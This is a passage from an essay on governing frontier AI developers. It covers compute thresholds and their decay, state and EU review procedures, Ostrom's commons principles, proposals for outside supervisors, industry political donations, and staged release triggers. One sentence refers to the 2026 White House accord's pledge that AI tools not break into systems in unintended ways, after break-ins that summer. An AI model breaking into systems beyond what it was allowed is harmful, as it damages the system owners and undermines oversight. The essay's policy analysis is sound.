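A threshold based on computation becomes a less reliable guide to capability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, put the improvement in efficiency at around 400% a year in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Taken literally, that means the same capability needs a fifth of the computation after a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 in a year and 4 × 10^24 in two, which is below even the EU's threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed had halved about every eight months. At that slower rate, the model would fall below the EU's threshold after a little more than two years.

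A computing threshold may later miss the kind of model that worried legislators when they chose it. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more small firms can afford to pass 10^26 operations, although by then their models may be far behind the leaders'. Ball emphasises this second problem. He also points out that many thresholds set before "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run, would have missed them. California's definition counts that extra training, but not the computing a model uses while it answers.

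Ball would rather regulate the company than the model, because a company's identity changes more slowly. Regulating the company would also cover its internal practices and smaller models. But legislators would still have to decide which companies to regulate, and the rules might again miss a new laboratory with one dangerous model and few customers.

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have different ways of correcting an outdated threshold. California's first yearly review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. But the department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Officials in New York and Illinois will also recommend updates, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. The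 European Commission can change its threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is faster, but it lets developers concentrate their lobbying on one office.

A rule based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly than one based on the number of operations used to train it. But capability tests take longer than counting operations and may be inconclusive, and a developer can't use them to learn its duties before it starts training. Legislators could use the number of operations to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide which safeguards they need.

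### Checks by outsiders

Someone outside the company also has to notice when it breaks a rule. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described how the Swiss village of Törbel managed its shared summer pasture. Under a rule from 1517, villagers could not send more cows there than they could feed through the winter. Each family's limit therefore changed with its means, and neighbours could check it by looking in the family's barn.

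In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. They include clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for the people affected, monitors who answer to them, and penalties that start small and grow. For larger systems, she recommended several layers of organisation. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for most of the principles. But the villagers knew one another, expected to share the pasture for life, and could recover from one bad summer. An AI developer's rivals can't inspect its work, and the people it might harm have no say in the rules.

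Ostrom later promoted "polycentric" governance, in which several partly independent authorities overlap. If three authorities each independently had a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous release, at least one would notice 97% of the time. But if each could halt releases alone and halted 5% of the safe ones, together they would halt 14% of the safe ones. And if all three relied on the same report from the developer, they would probably miss the same dangers.

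*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers begin by publishing two documents. A governance map would show who can start, stop or overrule each kind of important decision. A decision register would record, before the company acts, who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary without the objectors' names. The ten people could draw their map in five minutes. It would show that nobody can overrule the chief executive, which is useful to know before the project grows to a thousand staff.

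Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication doesn't stop anything. Their next step is a contract that gives an independent supervisor inside the company the power to halt certain actions, such as a very large training run. A shared fund would pay the supervisor so that the developer couldn't withhold the money. They model this on bank supervision, but admit that Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 even though its Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had raised concerns for years. They also admit that a developer could withdraw from the contract just when a halt would harm it most.

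The proposal is untested. Its fifty historical examples, from football referees to quarantine, illustrate it but don't show how often such checks work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they disclose. Still, the first step requires little and would let outsiders see later whether a developer had removed a check.

Ball proposes that the government license private supervisors, which would compete with one another. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer has more to lose in court as it grows, so this protection should become more attractive. The weakness is that developers might choose the most lenient supervisor. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to be willing to revoke a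 popular supervisor's licence.

The White House accord of September 2026 depends even more on goodwill, because nobody can enforce it in court. Six technology executives signed it on behalf of their companies. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools don't break into systems in unintended ways. These commitments are sensible given the break-ins that summer.

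| Check | Can an outsider stop a release? | What if the developer wants to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Published map and register | No | It stops publishing, and people notice |
| Supervisor under a contract | Yes, for the actions listed | It withdraws on whatever terms the contract sets |
| Licensed private supervisor | That depends on the standard it sets | It loses its protection from lawsuits |
| White House accord | No | It faces criticism, and perhaps an angry president |
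| Illinois audit | No | It would have to avoid the state |
| EU AI Act | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | It would have to leave the EU market |

In Illinois, large developers will choose and pay their own auditors, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. New York will instead charge large developers for the costs of a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Developers can't dismiss that office for being strict, so New York's approach is closer to bank supervision on this point.

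### When the regulated help write the rules

A developer that can't escape a law may still try to change it. Reuters reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife, Anna, to the political group Leading the Future. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders gave another $50 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave at least $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state rules on AI.

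Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding its opponents. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI doesn't mean opposing regulation. A spokesman for Leading the Future said the group wanted a strong and responsible national framework. The New York Times reported in September that the Brockmans had backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million.

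There is a respectable argument for one national law, since developers would not have to follow fifty different ones. Anthropic's position may also serve its interests, because it can afford strict rules more easily than a smaller rival can. But growth makes this kind of donation more rewarding. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, a month's delay might cost about $540 million, on the assumptions used earlier for safety promises. A $25 million donation would then pay off if it raised the chance of avoiding the delay by five percentage points. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, the same delay would cost about $8 million, which is less than the donation.

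Money has not kept AI regulation off the agenda. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Nobody can say how the elections would have gone without the donations.

The next federal bill could block or allow tighter state rules. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audits and the broadest limits on the states would have expired after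 three years unless Congress renewed them. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan is now reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict, leaving states free to set stricter rules.

### The case against binding early

These rules may do harm if a project adopts them too soon. Early on, the people who write the rules know least about what they are regulating, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. Legislators who chose thresholds before reasoning models existed have already had this problem. The same rule also takes a larger share of a small project's revenue. An audit that costs $2 million would take 10% of the imaginary developer's revenue in 2027, a third of 1% in 2030, and almost nothing from a company the size of Anthropic. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services to narrow the gap, but they don't expect these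 services to close it. Finally, a founder who keeps control to protect the mission may turn out to be a danger themselves.

Staged triggers deal with much of the first two objections. The ten people could keep their simple release rule and agree now on what will replace it:

| Trigger, whichever part comes first | Rule for releases |
|---|---|
| None | The chief executive approves |
| 100,000 weekly users, or a model that can write working attack software | A second person, whom she can't dismiss, must also approve |
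| 10 million weekly users, or a hospital that depends on the model | An outside body can also halt a release for 30 days |
| The project's own models do most of its research | The same checks apply to models that it uses only internally |

The numbers are invented, and the ten people would surely get some of them wrong. But the checks would hardly burden a small project, and the ten could agree on them before anyone had billions to lose. A trigger also needs a default, such as treating a model as dangerous until someone has tested it. Otherwise, a chief executive could avoid the second signature by never testing for attack software.

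One drawback of triggers is that people may try to stay just below them. French firms face extra duties once they have 50 employees, and an unusually large number stop at 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) estimated that these duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. An AI developer might similarly stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. That would do no harm if it made the model less capable, but the developer might get the same capability another way. Adding duties in smaller steps would weaken the incentive but make the rule more complicated.

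Scheduled review helps with rules that people wrote in ignorance. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because by then most of the adults who had accepted it would be dead. In a company that doubles its staff every year, most employees have had no say in any rule more than a year old. James Madison replied to Jefferson that regular expiry would make government unstable and encourage factions to fight over each renewal. An AI developer could expect similar fights, and by the renewal date the people who want a weaker rule may be much richer than its defenders.

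It therefore matters whether the power or the check on it expires. Under the June draft, audits would have ended if Congress did nothing. Bebchuk and Kastiel would instead let a founder's extra votes end if stockholders did nothing. The ten people could follow the second model by giving the chief executive sole authority over releases for two years, then requiring a second signature unless the others renew her authority. If everyone forgets or can't agree, she faces more checks. The second signature might delay every release pointlessly, but the board could correct that with a vote.

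An expiry date for founders' control is harder to judge in an AI company than in an ordinary one. When the founders' extra votes end, power usually passes to the other stockholders, and they may want faster releases than the founders did. Bebchuk and Kastiel were mainly concerned with the company's value, so they could reasonably trust stockholders to decide. An AI project would need to give the decision to someone who cares about people outside the company, understands the models and doesn't profit from a launch. Anthropic has tried to find such people as trustees, and OpenAI as foundation directors, but nobody has yet shown how to choose people who will stay independent and competent after the founders have gone.
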